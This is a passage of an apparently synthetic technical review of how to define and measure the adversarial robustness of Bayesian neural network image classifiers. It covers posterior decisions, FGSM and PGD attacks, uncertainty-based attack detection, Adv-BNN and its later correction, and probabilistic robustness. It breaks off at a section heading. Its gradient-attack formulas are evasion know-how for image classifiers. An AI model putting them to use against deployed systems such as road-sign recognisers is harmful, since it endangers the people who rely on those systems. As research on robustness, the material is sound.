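# How to define and measure the adversarial robustness of Bayesian neural network classifiers

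## Bayesian classifiers, their decisions and adversarial examples

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, and uses a list of numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for each possible class. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single list. Each set of weights drawn from that distribution defines an ordinary, deterministic network, called a sampled model. Averaging the class probabilities of many sampled models gives a different classifier. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it. Some sampled models can mislabel an altered input that the averaged classifier still labels correctly.

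Suppose a BNN consists of three equally probable networks, and the task is to tell speed-limit signs from warning signs. The photograph x shows a speed-limit sign, and x′ and x″ are two altered copies of it. The table gives the probability that each network assigns to "speed limit", the correct class.

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Class by average | Class by majority vote |
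|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | speed limit | speed limit (3 to 0) |
| x′ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.57 | speed limit | speed limit (2 to 1) |
| x″ | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.38 | warning | speed limit (2 to 1) |

Network 1 mislabels x′, but the average classifies it correctly. The average mislabels x″, even though two of the three networks are right, because Network 3 assigns a very high probability to the wrong label. Whether this BNN is robust to x′ therefore depends on which classifier is meant.

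### From the posterior to a decision

Bayesian learning begins with a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w before any data. The training data D enter through the likelihood p(D | w), which measures how well a given set of weights accounts for the labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

For a new input x, the class probabilities come from averaging over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive:

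p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In the three-network example, the integral is the average of three numbers. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real BNN, so researchers usually average over a finite number of draws instead.

A probability is not yet an answer. As Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, set it out, the final decision is the one with the smallest expected loss under the posterior predictive. The standard choice for classification is the 0-1 loss, which charges 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Announcing class i then costs 1 − p(i | x, D) on average, so the best answer is the class with the highest averaged probability:

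ŷ(x) = argmaxᵢ E_w[ softmaxᵢ(f_w(x)) ]

Here f_w(x) denotes the raw scores of the network with weights w, and the softmax function converts them into class probabilities. The class ŷ(x) is the posterior decision, which depends on both the posterior and the loss. If the loss for missing a warning sign were three times the loss for a false alarm, the expected loss at x′ would be 3 × 0.43 ≈ 1.3 for "speed limit" and 0.57 for "warning", so the decision would change to "warning" even though the networks stayed the same. Robustness research on BNN classifiers mostly assumes the 0-1 loss.

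A majority vote counts only each network's preferred class and ignores its confidence, which is why it disagrees with averaging the probabilities at x″. In the theoretical literature, a theorem about "the majority vote" may concern either rule, depending on what the voters return. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) defines a "majority vote" for two classes, coded −1 and +1, as the sign of the voters' average output. If the voters return only −1 or +1, this is a vote in the everyday sense, but they may also return any value in between. If each network returns 2p − 1, where p is its probability for class +1, the same formula gives the averaged decision.

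### Where the draws come from

The exact posterior of a neural network cannot be computed in practice, so every practical BNN approximates it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is lower where the weights are more probable. It repeatedly gives the particle a random push, simulates its path, and accepts or rejects the end point. In the limit of a long run, the recorded positions are draws from the exact posterior. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) report in *Attacking Bayes* that researchers commonly call HMC the "gold standard", but that in practice it is limited to models with at most a few hundred thousand parameters.

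Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, usually Gaussians with a separate mean and variance for each weight. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how much one distribution differs from another. After fitting, drawing weights from the approximation takes very little computation. But if the true posterior lies outside the family, further computation cannot remove the error.

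Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so each pass through the network uses a different subset and counts as one draw. Feng and colleagues class it as a particularly simple form of variational inference.

Every robustness figure for a BNN thus describes the posterior approximation that produced the draws. Wicker and colleagues accordingly write p(w | D) for whatever distribution HMC or variational inference returned. A guarantee about that distribution does not carry over to the exact posterior, or to another BNN trained on the same data with a different method.

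### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

To make "altered slightly" precise, researchers fix a set of inputs that the attacker may submit, the allowed set T. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the original input. It contains every x̃ for which

maxⱼ |x̃ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε

so no single pixel moves by more than ε, though all of them may move at once. Feng and colleagues used the customary radii: 0.3 for MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), 0.1 for FashionMNIST (the same format with items of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is barely visible, while 0.3 is plainly visible on a digit that a person can still read. "Imperceptible" is a loose description of what these experiments allow.

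Within T the attacker looks for the input with the highest loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability for the correct class. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(ŷ(x), y))

In this formula, ŷ(x) denotes the classifier's output probabilities and y the true class. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, the largest increase within the ball would come from changing every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, which is given by the sign of the gradient. The loss would then rise by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Because this sum runs over all pixels, a small change to each one can raise the loss considerably. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, an average absolute entry of 0.01 and ε = 0.3, the increase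 is 0.3 × 784 × 0.01 ≈ 2.4, which lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to about 0.09.

Real networks are not linear over the whole ball, and one long step often lands somewhere poor. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and moves the result back into T whenever a step has left it:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj_T( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(ŷ(xₜ), y)) )

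Researchers typically run the attack for 10, 20 or 40 steps. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, this figure never understates the tested classifier's true robustness, but it can overstate it if the attack is too weak to find adversarial examples that exist.

Both formulas were written for a classifier with one output, but a BNN has several outputs that could be used. The attack searches for inputs like x′ if the loss uses Network 1's probabilities, and for inputs like x″ if it uses the averaged probabilities. The output used in the loss therefore determines which classifier is attacked, even if the experimenter meant to measure the robustness of a different one.

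An attack also assumes a threat model, which Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, divide into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be one particular wrong class (a targeted attack) or any wrong class (an untargeted one). Capability is the allowed set. A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker has to query the model or develop the attack on a substitute model. For a BNN, Feng and colleagues specify that a white-box attacker knows the entire model and can draw samples from its posterior. This attacker does not necessarily know which weights the system will draw next.

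### Three ways to deploy a BNN

The obvious way to deploy a Bayesian classifier is to average many draws and output the posterior decision. Feng and colleagues treat this as the natural deployment and measure accuracy with 100 draws, while their attack uses 10 draws at each step. The number of draws visibly affects decisions near the boundary between classes. At x′ the exact average is 0.57, which is on the correct side, but a system that averaged ten random draws from the three networks would wrongly output "warning" about one time in five. With a hundred draws, it would do so less than one time in a hundred.

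A second option is to answer each query with one fresh draw. Learning theorists call this the Gibbs classifier. Germain and colleagues point out that it can give two different answers to the same input. Its error rate can also differ greatly from that of the combined decision. In an extreme case they describe, the voters are on average barely better than chance on every input, so the combined vote never errs while the Gibbs classifier is wrong almost half the time.

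In the other direction, a well-known limit says that the error rate of a majority vote over plain −1/+1 voters is at most twice that of a single draw, because the vote is wrong only when at least half the voters by weight are wrong. This limit does not carry over to averaged probabilities if one only counts the draws that err. At x″ the averaged decision is always wrong, but a single draw is wrong only one time in three. Germain and colleagues keep the factor of two for graded voters by scoring each draw with a linear loss, which for these networks equals the probability assigned to the wrong class. That loss averages 0.62 at x″, so the inequality holds again. An averaged decision can fail even when only a tiny share of the posterior is wrong, provided that share is confident and the rest is close to undecided.

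This matters because theorists often study one classifier to learn about the other. PAC-Bayesian theory proves upper limits on the error of such combinations. According to *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026), most PAC-Bayesian analyses still do not directly control the gap between the vote's error on the training data and on new data. A classical approach bounds the vote's error using the single-draw classifier. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) makes the same substitution under attack, using the average error of the individual voters because the vote's adversarial error is not differentiable.

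The remaining deployment is a deterministic ensemble, which draws a finite set of networks once, stores them, and averages those same networks for every query. HMC already provides such a set, since its output is a list of samples. Sampling error no longer varies between queries. A stored set of ten networks would classify x′ the same way every time, and about one in five such sets would get it wrong. The threat model then includes whether a white-box attacker knows the stored networks or only the posterior behind them. The formal definitions also separate sampled models from the averaged answer, using probabilistic robustness for the former and decision robustness for the latter.

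### "Bayesian network" in the older sense

In statistics and AI, a "Bayesian network" is a directed graphical model in which nodes stand for variables, arrows for direct dependence, and a table at each node holds conditional probabilities. A model that links a disease to its symptoms becomes a classifier when a user computes the probability of the disease given the symptoms and compares it with a threshold. The tables usually hold fixed numbers, so there is no posterior over parameters to sample from. The research that compares sampled models with posterior decisions concerns neural networks, but the definitions need only a posterior over parameters, so they would also apply to a graphical classifier with a posterior over its tables. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) formulates the posterior predictive and the attacks on it for Bayesian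 models in general, with linear and logistic regression among its examples.

For graphical classifiers with fixed parameters, robustness has a meaning of its own: the smallest number of features that someone must change to flip the decision. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, compile the classifier into a decision diagram, a branching structure that reproduces its decisions exactly, and verify its behaviour on that. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, a paper about networks with 0/1 inputs and outputs that have no posterior, write the same notion as a formula:

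r_f(x) = min { d(x, x̃) : f(x̃) ≠ f(x) }

where d counts the features on which two inputs differ. One of their examples is a unit that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52, and a simple graphical classifier, naive Bayes, has the same weighted-sum form. At A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 no single change flips the output, but setting both A and B to 0 does, so the robustness is 2. At A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 it is 1.

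Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether the robustness exceeds a given number is coNP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Computing robustness on a compiled decision diagram takes time proportional to the diagram's size, but building the diagram can itself require a great deal of computation. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) extends this definition from binary features to features with several discrete values. Yang and colleagues study pipelines in which neural networks feed their outputs into a graphical model. They instead measure how far a bounded change to the input can move the final output probability, whether or not the decision flips.

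## Early claims and the first correction of the attacks, 2017 to 2019

Early researchers hoped that averaging over the posterior would keep a BNN's decision correct under attack, or at least that the sampled models would disagree when the decision was wrong, so that a system could treat the disagreement as a warning. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) proposed both ideas in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* and found support only for the second. The early experiments therefore concentrated on detection, where the system may refuse to answer.

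### Why disagreement might reveal an attack

Natural images occupy only a thin region, called the image manifold, of the space of all possible pixel values. The training data lie on this manifold and largely determine a network's outputs there, but networks that fit the data equally well can give quite different outputs elsewhere. If an attacker's changes push an image off the manifold, the sampled models should therefore disagree about it more than about the original. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) used this as a working assumption in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, and Smith and Gal (2018) treated it as a hypothesis in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*.

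The argument holds only if adversarial examples lie off the data manifold and posterior draws vary enough to disagree there. Even if the first condition is met, draws from a crude posterior approximation may all make the same mistake.

It also needs a measure of disagreement. The entropy of the averaged prediction, H = −Σ p log p, will not do, because it is high for any ambiguous image. If a digit is drawn halfway between a 1 and a 7, every sampled model may output 50/50, and there is no attack to report. Smith and Gal therefore recommend the mutual information between the label and the weights, which subtracts the entropy that the sampled models have individually:

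I(y; w | x, D) = H[ p(y | x, D) ] − E_w[ H[ p(y | x, w) ] ]

For the three networks from the road-sign example, the mutual information is 0.02 (in natural-log units) on the clean photograph x and rises to 0.15 on x′, where Network 1 disagrees with the other two. If all three networks had output 0.57 for x′, the averaged prediction and its entropy would be unchanged, but the mutual information would be zero. Feinman's group used a simpler quantity, the variance of the outputs across draws. Smith and Gal show that this variance is the leading term, up to a constant, in a series expansion of the mutual information, which may be why the variance worked about as well.

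They also point out that the mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, because the subtracted term cannot be negative. An attacker who makes the averaged prediction confidently wrong therefore also lowers the mutual information. If there are two classes and the averaged prediction puts 0.99 on the wrong one, the mutual information is at most 0.056. Disagreement can therefore give a strong signal only for attacks that leave the averaged prediction fairly uncertain.

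### The detection experiments

Feinman and colleagues trained dropout networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and altered test images with four attacks. Their attack formulas contain one fixed set of parameters, which implies that they attacked the deterministic network with dropout switched off, though they do not state this explicitly. After the attacks, they ran 50 dropout draws on each altered image and recorded the variance. They combined it with a density score, which measures how close an image is to training images of the predicted class in the network's last hidden layer.

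A classifier trained on both scores separated adversarial images from normal and randomly perturbed ones with an overall AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. (AUC is the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random harmless one, so 50% is guessing.)

One of their own results already suggested a weakness in the uncertainty score. They ran two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps much as PGD does. When the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, 83.4% of the altered CIFAR-10 images had a higher variance than their originals. When it continued well past that point, only 4.0% did, so ranking by variance alone would have made nearly all of these images look safer than their originals. The combined detector still caught most of them because the density score worked on them.

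Rawat and colleagues attacked the average prediction of four kinds of BNN on MNIST. They estimated the posterior predictive with 100 draws and took one FGSM step on its loss. Accuracy fell rapidly as the radius grew, while the mutual information, the entropy and the share of draws outside the most common class all rose. Rawat and colleagues concluded that BNNs are vulnerable but could be used to detect attacks. A single step on MNIST is a weak test of detection because the attacker cannot adjust the perturbation or lower the uncertainty afterwards.

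Smith and Gal used more realistic images, high-resolution photographs of cats and dogs. Their model was a large pre-trained network (a ResNet) with dropout only just before its new final layer, so most of it was deterministic. They attacked this network once with dropout off and once as a Monte Carlo dropout model that averaged 20 draws. For attacks on the dropout model at the smaller of two radii, the mutual information detected adversarial images with an AUC of 0.73 under BIM, 0.66 under a variant with momentum, and 0.56 under the one-step attack. The entropy had an AUC of 0.07 under BIM, far below 0.5, which means that the averaged prediction was more confident on adversarial images than on harmless ones. Feng and colleagues later traced the apparent detection to errors in the code.

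In the same table, BIM at that radius changed the label on 90.0% of images for the dropout model and 75.7% for the deterministic network, and the other two attacks also changed more labels for the dropout model. These results call into question Smith and Gal's statement that dropout networks are harder to attack than deterministic ones. Smith and Gal did not present dropout as a convincing defence. In a two-dimensional map of MNIST, they found "holes", regions where the dropout network was confident even though the decoded images were nonsense. They attributed the holes to the dropout approximation, which seemed to cover only one cluster of good weights. A small ensemble of separately trained dropout networks filled some of the holes.

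### Attackers who took the detector into account

An attacker who knows that a system raises an alarm when the draws disagree can search for inputs on which the draws agree on a wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner (2017) did this to the dropout detector of Feinman's group, one of ten detectors examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. The detector caught 96% of adversarial images from two weaker attacks on MNIST, with fewer than 1% false alarms. It caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when Carlini and Wagner used their own stronger attack, aimed only at the unprotected network.

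Their first attempt to fool the classifier and the detector together failed, and the detector still caught 60%. The reason was numerical. The variance depends on probabilities, whose size changes by orders of magnitude during the search, and no single setting of the attack could balance it against the other terms. So they dropped the variance from the objective. They drew K dropout networks, held them fixed, and searched for a small change that would make every one of them output a chosen wrong class t. For network k with raw scores Zₖ, the quantity to minimise was

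ℓₖ(x̃) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zₖᵢ(x̃) − Zₖₜ(x̃), −κ )

summed over the K networks, plus a penalty on the distance from the original image. If enough fixed networks agree on t, a new dropout draw will very probably agree as well, and the variance will be low without any term for it.

The attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it had to change the images more. The average Euclidean distance from the original rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where the changes were almost noticeable. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, and the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called the dropout defence the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". If the allowed set of changes were small enough, the extra distance the attack needed would count as robustness.

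Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, reached BNNs by a detour. The uncertainty of a BNN changes too abruptly from one input to the next for an easy search, so they attacked a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model that places a distribution directly on functions and has smoother outputs. They looked for the smallest change δ that satisfied two conditions:

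confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 in the wrong class, and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

The search succeeded on every image, although the confidence often ended just short of the target, at about 0.948. They then gave the altered inputs to a BNN and recorded the mean and variance of its draws. The BNN misclassified many of these inputs with high confidence and low variance. For comparison, they also tested the BNN on adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network. On these, it showed the usual pattern of low uncertainty on correct answers and high uncertainty on wrong ones.

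The tasks were small. They were spam detection and pairs of MNIST or FashionMNIST classes, with 750 training samples for the Gaussian process. The BNN was not attacked directly, but the result is still a counterexample to the idea that uncertainty can serve as an alarm for adversarial inputs. It also suggests that two quite different Bayesian models can be wrongly certain on the same inputs.

### Adv-BNN: training the posterior under attack

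Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst altered version that an attack can find, and teaches the network to label that version correctly. By 2018 it was among the most successful defences for ordinary networks. In *Adv-BNN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) combined it with variational inference and claimed that random weights add robustness when the training is adversarial. They did not claim that a BNN is robust by itself. In their tests, a BNN trained without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary network, and attacks transferred easily between the two.

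Ordinary variational inference chooses an approximate posterior q that explains the training labels well while staying close to the prior. In Adv-BNN, q is the usual set of independent Gaussians, with means μ and standard deviations exp(s), and it has to explain the labels at the worst input in each allowed set:

max over μ, s of  Σᵢ min_{x̃ᵢ ∈ T(xᵢ)} E_{w∼q}[ log p(yᵢ | x̃ᵢ, w) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

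The inner minimum represents the attack. Minimising the expected log-probability of the correct label is the same as maximising the average cross-entropy of the sampled models. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. Liu and colleagues multiplied it by a factor α between 0 and 1 because at full weight it can be too strong for large models or small datasets.

For each training batch, an attack first produces the altered images. The algorithm then holds these images fixed, draws weights as w = μ + exp(s) · noise, computes the loss, and updates μ and s. Learning both μ and s for each weight doubles the number of parameters. At prediction time, the method averages the class probabilities from several weight draws, and 10 to 20 draws were enough in the reported tests.

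The attack, both in training and in evaluation, was PGD with one change. At every step it drew a new set of weights and followed the gradient of that one sampled model:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj_T( xₜ + η ∇ₓ L(f_wₜ(xₜ), y) ),  with wₜ drawn afresh from q

Here η is the step size. Liu and colleagues argued that the noise in the gradients would cancel over many steps. Under this attack, Adv-BNN looked far more robust than ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.035, its robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 31.1% for adversarial training. On STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 colour photographs with only 5,000 training images, the figures were 37.6% and 27.4% at the same radius, and 21.1% and 7.0% at 0.07. On a 143-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, they were 24.6% and 7.5% at radius 0.02. Liu and colleagues also ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps and saw little further change in accuracy.

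### Zimmermann's averaged gradients

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, kept the trained model and changed the attack. A single sampled model can have a gradient that points in an unrepresentative direction, so he averaged the gradients of several draws before each step:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj_T( xₜ + η · (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f_wₜₖ(xₜ), y) )

He ran both attacks for 150 steps on STL-10 and averaged 40 draws for each prediction. The table shows accuracy in percent.

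| Network | No attack | Radius 0.035, one draw per step | Radius 0.035, averaged gradients | Radius 0.07, one draw per step | Radius 0.07, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, adversarially trained | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, trained with averaged gradients | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

An ordinary network has only one gradient, so it needs only one figure per radius. Compared with that baseline, Adv-BNN loses its lead at radius 0.035 and falls about two points behind at 0.07. Training with the better attack restores a small lead, which Zimmermann thought might come from the choice of training settings.

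The two attacks have the same objective. Drawing the weights and taking the gradient can change places, so the expected gradient of one random draw is the gradient of the average loss:

E_w[ ∇ₓ L(f_w(x), y) ] = ∇ₓ E_w[ L(f_w(x), y) ]

Each single-draw step therefore points in the right direction on average, and averaging K independent draws divides the variance of its error by K. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is roughly normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. One draw then gives the correct sign 58% of the time, and an average of 25 draws gives it 84% of the time. Over thousands of pixels, averaging makes the step much more accurate. The noise also explains why the 1,000-step check was not reassuring. A search with noisy steps of fixed size keeps wandering, so it can level off without having found the worst input.

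The equality holds for steps that use the gradient itself, as in Zimmermann's formulas and the appendix to *Adv-BNN*. The main text of *Adv-BNN* describes PGD with the sign of the gradient, and with sign steps the two methods can differ in direction as well as in noise. If a pixel's gradient is −1 for nine draws in ten and +20 for the tenth, the mean is +1.1, so averaging before taking the sign moves the pixel up, while taking the sign of one draw at a time moves it down in nine steps out of ten.

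Zimmermann's correction covers only one dataset, because he left out the other two due to problems in the published code. He also does not report how many draws he averaged at each attack step. Still, the drops from 37.6% to 30.3% and from 21.1% to 8.6% are solid evidence that the original attack overstated this model's robustness, since only the attack changed.

The conclusion that Adv-BNN has no advantage is less secure because it depends on a baseline that Zimmermann retuned. Against the original baseline of 27.4% and 7.0%, Adv-BNN would still lead by 2.9 and 1.6 points, instead of the 10.2 and 14.1 points first reported. Retuning also lowered the ordinary network's accuracy without an attack, from 63.2% in Liu and colleagues' table to 53.9% in his. Adv-BNN has about the same robust accuracy as the retuned network at radius 0.035 and is six points more accurate on unaltered images, so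 the random weights could still provide a small benefit.

### Three objectives for an attack

Lower noise does not help if the objective is the wrong one. An attacker with access to the posterior can maximise at least three different quantities over the allowed set:

- **the loss of one fixed draw:** −log p(y | x̃, w), with the same w throughout
- **the average loss:** E_w[ −log p(y | x̃, w) ]
- **the loss of the average:** −log E_w[ p(y | x̃, w) ]

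Attacking one fixed draw finds the weak points of a single sampled model, which other samples may not share. Adv-BNN's attack uses a new draw at each step, so it in effect maximises the average loss across draws. Zimmermann's attack also maximises this average loss. However, the posterior decision depends on the averaged probabilities, and only a loss computed from that average uses them.

Jensen's inequality relates the last two quantities. For a convex function, the function of an average is never larger than the average of the function, and −log is convex. Hence, at every input,

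−log E_w[ p(y | x̃, w) ] ≤ E_w[ −log p(y | x̃, w) ]

The average loss is thus an upper bound on the loss of the average. A defender can use this bound in training, because if the average loss is low at every allowed input, the loss of the average must also be low. But the loss of the average can stay low while the average loss rises, so an attacker who raises the average loss is not guaranteed to gain anything.

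Take three equally probable networks, two classes, and an allowed set in which the attacker has to choose between inputs A and B.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class, Networks 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.001 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.4 |
| Loss, Networks 1 / 2 / 3 | 6.91 / 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Average loss | 2.37 | 0.92 |
| Mean probability of the true class | 0.60 | 0.40 |
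| Loss of the average | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Posterior decision | correct | wrong |

An attacker who maximises the average of the networks' losses chooses A, which the posterior still classifies correctly. An attacker who maximises the loss of the networks' averaged prediction chooses B, which the posterior misclassifies. An attack on one fixed draw finds A if the draw is Network 1 and B otherwise. An experimenter who used only the average of the losses would record this image as robust, even though B is an adversarial example.

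The cause is that cross-entropy has no ceiling. Pushing Network 1 from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to its loss but takes only 0.003 off the averaged probability. A formula derived by Rawat and colleagues shows how the loss of the average avoids this. Its gradient is also a weighted average of the individual gradients, but each network's weight is proportional to the probability that it still assigns to the true class:

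∇ₓ( −log p̄ ) = Σₖ pₖ ∇ₓLₖ / Σₖ pₖ

where pₖ is that probability for network k, Lₖ is its loss, and p̄ is the mean of the pₖ. At A, Network 1 has a weight of 0.0006 and the other two have almost exactly one half each, so the search works on the networks that are still right. In the average loss every network keeps a weight of one third, however wrong it already is.

When all the networks classify an unaltered image confidently, the weights are nearly equal and both attacks start in the same direction. The attacks differ more as the networks' predictions diverge, but FGSM takes only one step. That may be why Rawat and colleagues saw similar uncertainties when they tried both versions.

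Carlini and Wagner's objective also sums over separate networks, but each network's loss stops falling once it outputs the wrong class by the margin κ. With κ = 0 and two classes, the sum at B is zero, the minimum, while at A Networks 2 and 3 still contribute 2.2 each, so their attack would choose B. The attack also suited its target, a detector based on disagreement between draws, which fails only if nearly every draw gives the same wrong answer.

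The average loss does match one decision rule exactly. The appendix to *Adv-BNN* describes the prediction as the class with the lowest average loss, which is the class with the highest geometric mean of the networks' probabilities. At A, the geometric mean is 0.09 for the true class and 0.22 for the other one, so A would fool a classifier that used this rule. But the prediction formula in the main text uses the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, and A does not fool a classifier that uses that formula.

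With two classes and a perfect search, maximising the loss of the averaged prediction finds an adversarial example for the posterior decision whenever one exists. With more classes, this is not guaranteed. The search could return an input where the true class has an averaged probability of only 0.30 but is still the most probable, because the rest is spread over many wrong classes, and miss an input where the true class has 0.45 and a single wrong class has 0.55. Running a targeted attack on each wrong class in turn would restore the guarantee.

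"Expectation over transformation", the usual name for attacks on randomised classifiers, can refer to different objectives. Anish Athalye and colleagues developed the method to make adversarial examples that still fool a classifier when the viewpoint, rotation or lighting changes, by optimising over many random transformations. Researchers later used it to attack defences with random components. Liu and colleagues took it to mean maximising the expected loss, and Zimmermann cited the same idea for averaging gradients. Feng and colleagues use the name for the loss of the expected prediction and call an expectation of gradients a weaker attack when the loss is convex. Even the lower figures for Adv-BNN, 30.3% and 8.6%, come from an attack on the average loss, so by Feng and colleagues' standard the robust accuracy of its posterior decision could be lower still.

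## Probabilistic robustness and its estimation by sampling, 2019

Zimmermann's correction of Adv-BNN showed how far measured robustness can fall under a stronger attack. For ordinary networks, researchers could avoid this problem by using a verifier, a program that can prove that no input in the allowed set T changes a network's output by more than a stated amount. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) applied verifiers to BNNs. A verifier can determine whether T contains an input that exceeds this limit for any one sampled model, but the answer may differ between models drawn from the posterior. They proposed measuring robustness by the probability, over the posterior, that T contains such an input.

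In Cardelli and colleagues' definition, only the weights are random, and the input is always the worst one in T. Some statistical methods for ordinary networks instead draw random inputs and count the errors, but Cardelli and colleagues consider this unsuitable for safety-critical uses because adversarial examples often occupy a negligible part of the input space.

### Two variants of the definition

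One variant concerns the class probabilities that a sampled model outputs. For a test input x and a threshold δ, it asks for

p₁ = P_w( some x̃ in T has |σ(f_w(x̃)) − σ(f_w(x))| > δ )

where σ(f_w(x)) is the list of class probabilities from the network with weights w, and the bars stand for a chosen measure of distance, such as the largest change in any class probability. The BNN is robust at x with probability at least 1 − η if p₁ ≤ η. The set T has to be bounded but need not be a ball around x. It could even be a list of inputs produced by a particular attack.

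The other variant concerns labels:

p₂ = P( some x̃ in T has m(x̃) ≠ m(x) )

Here m(x) is a random label drawn from the posterior predictive distribution. If the probabilities are 0.80 for "speed limit" and 0.20 for "warning", m(x) is "warning" one time in five.

The softmax variant, p₁, includes only model uncertainty, which arises because many sets of weights fit the training data. It has no other source of randomness once the weights are fixed. The label variant, p₂, also includes data uncertainty, which is noise in the labels, as with the digit drawn halfway between a 1 and a 7.

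This makes the label variant strict wherever the model is unsure. Suppose every sampled model outputs 0.5 for each of two classes throughout T. The outputs are the same for every input in T, so p₁ is zero for every δ. But two labels drawn independently from these probabilities differ half the time, so the probability of being safe is at best about 0.5, or about 0.1 with ten equally likely classes. A low score under the label variant can therefore mean either that an attacker has an effective input or that the image is ambiguous.

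The formula for p₂ does not specify how the random labels of neighbouring inputs are related. If each of infinitely many inputs received its own independent label, some label would almost certainly differ, and no model with any uncertainty would be safe. Cardelli and colleagues' procedure avoids this by drawing one label for x, finding the input in T where the sampled network gives that class its lowest probability, and testing whether the label changes there. They do not say how the network's label at that input is chosen, but the natural reading is that it is the network's most probable class. This fits a remark in their appendix that the label variant behaves much like the softmax variant with δ set to about the change needed for a misclassification.

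Neither variant depends on whether the original label was correct. The conference version of *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* states that it considers changes in prediction, independent of the true class. A BNN whose networks all confidently give the same wrong label throughout T therefore gets a perfect score in both variants. P_safe probabilistic robustness is stricter because it requires the correct class on every input in T. Cardelli and colleagues also stress that their measures come before any decision procedure. The measures therefore do not describe the posterior decision, for which later researchers introduced decision robustness.

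### The weights come before the input

Both variants draw the weights first and then search for a bad input, so each sampled model can fail on a different input. For the three road-sign networks from the opening example, let T contain the photograph x and its altered copies x′ and x″. Network 1's probability for "speed limit" falls from 0.90 to 0.20 at x′, and Network 3's falls from 0.70 to 0.05 at x″. Network 2's changes by at most 0.25. With δ = 0.3, two of the three networks have a bad input, so p₁ = 2/3 and the robustness is 1/3. P_safe is also 1/3, because only Network 2 labels all three images correctly.

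An attacker who had to submit an image before the system drew a network would do worse. At x′ only Network 1 is wrong, and at x″ only Network 3 is, so the fresh-draw risk is 1/3. The attacker succeeds two times in three only by seeing the draw and then choosing the image to suit it. In general,

max over x̃ in T of P_w( f_w is wrong at x̃ ) ≤ P_w( f_w is wrong somewhere in T )

and the gap can be very large. If a posterior consisted of a hundred equally probable networks, each with one bad input that fooled no other network, P_safe would be zero, yet any single submitted image would fool a fresh draw only one time in a hundred.

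The label variant gives an even lower probability of being safe for the road signs. If the label drawn for x is "speed limit" (probability 0.80), only Network 2 assigns that label throughout T. If it is "warning", every network assigns a different label somewhere in T. On the reading above, the probability of being safe is therefore 0.80 × 1/3 ≈ 0.27. Even if T contained only a copy of x altered too slightly to change any output, the probability would be only 0.80.

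### The sampling algorithm

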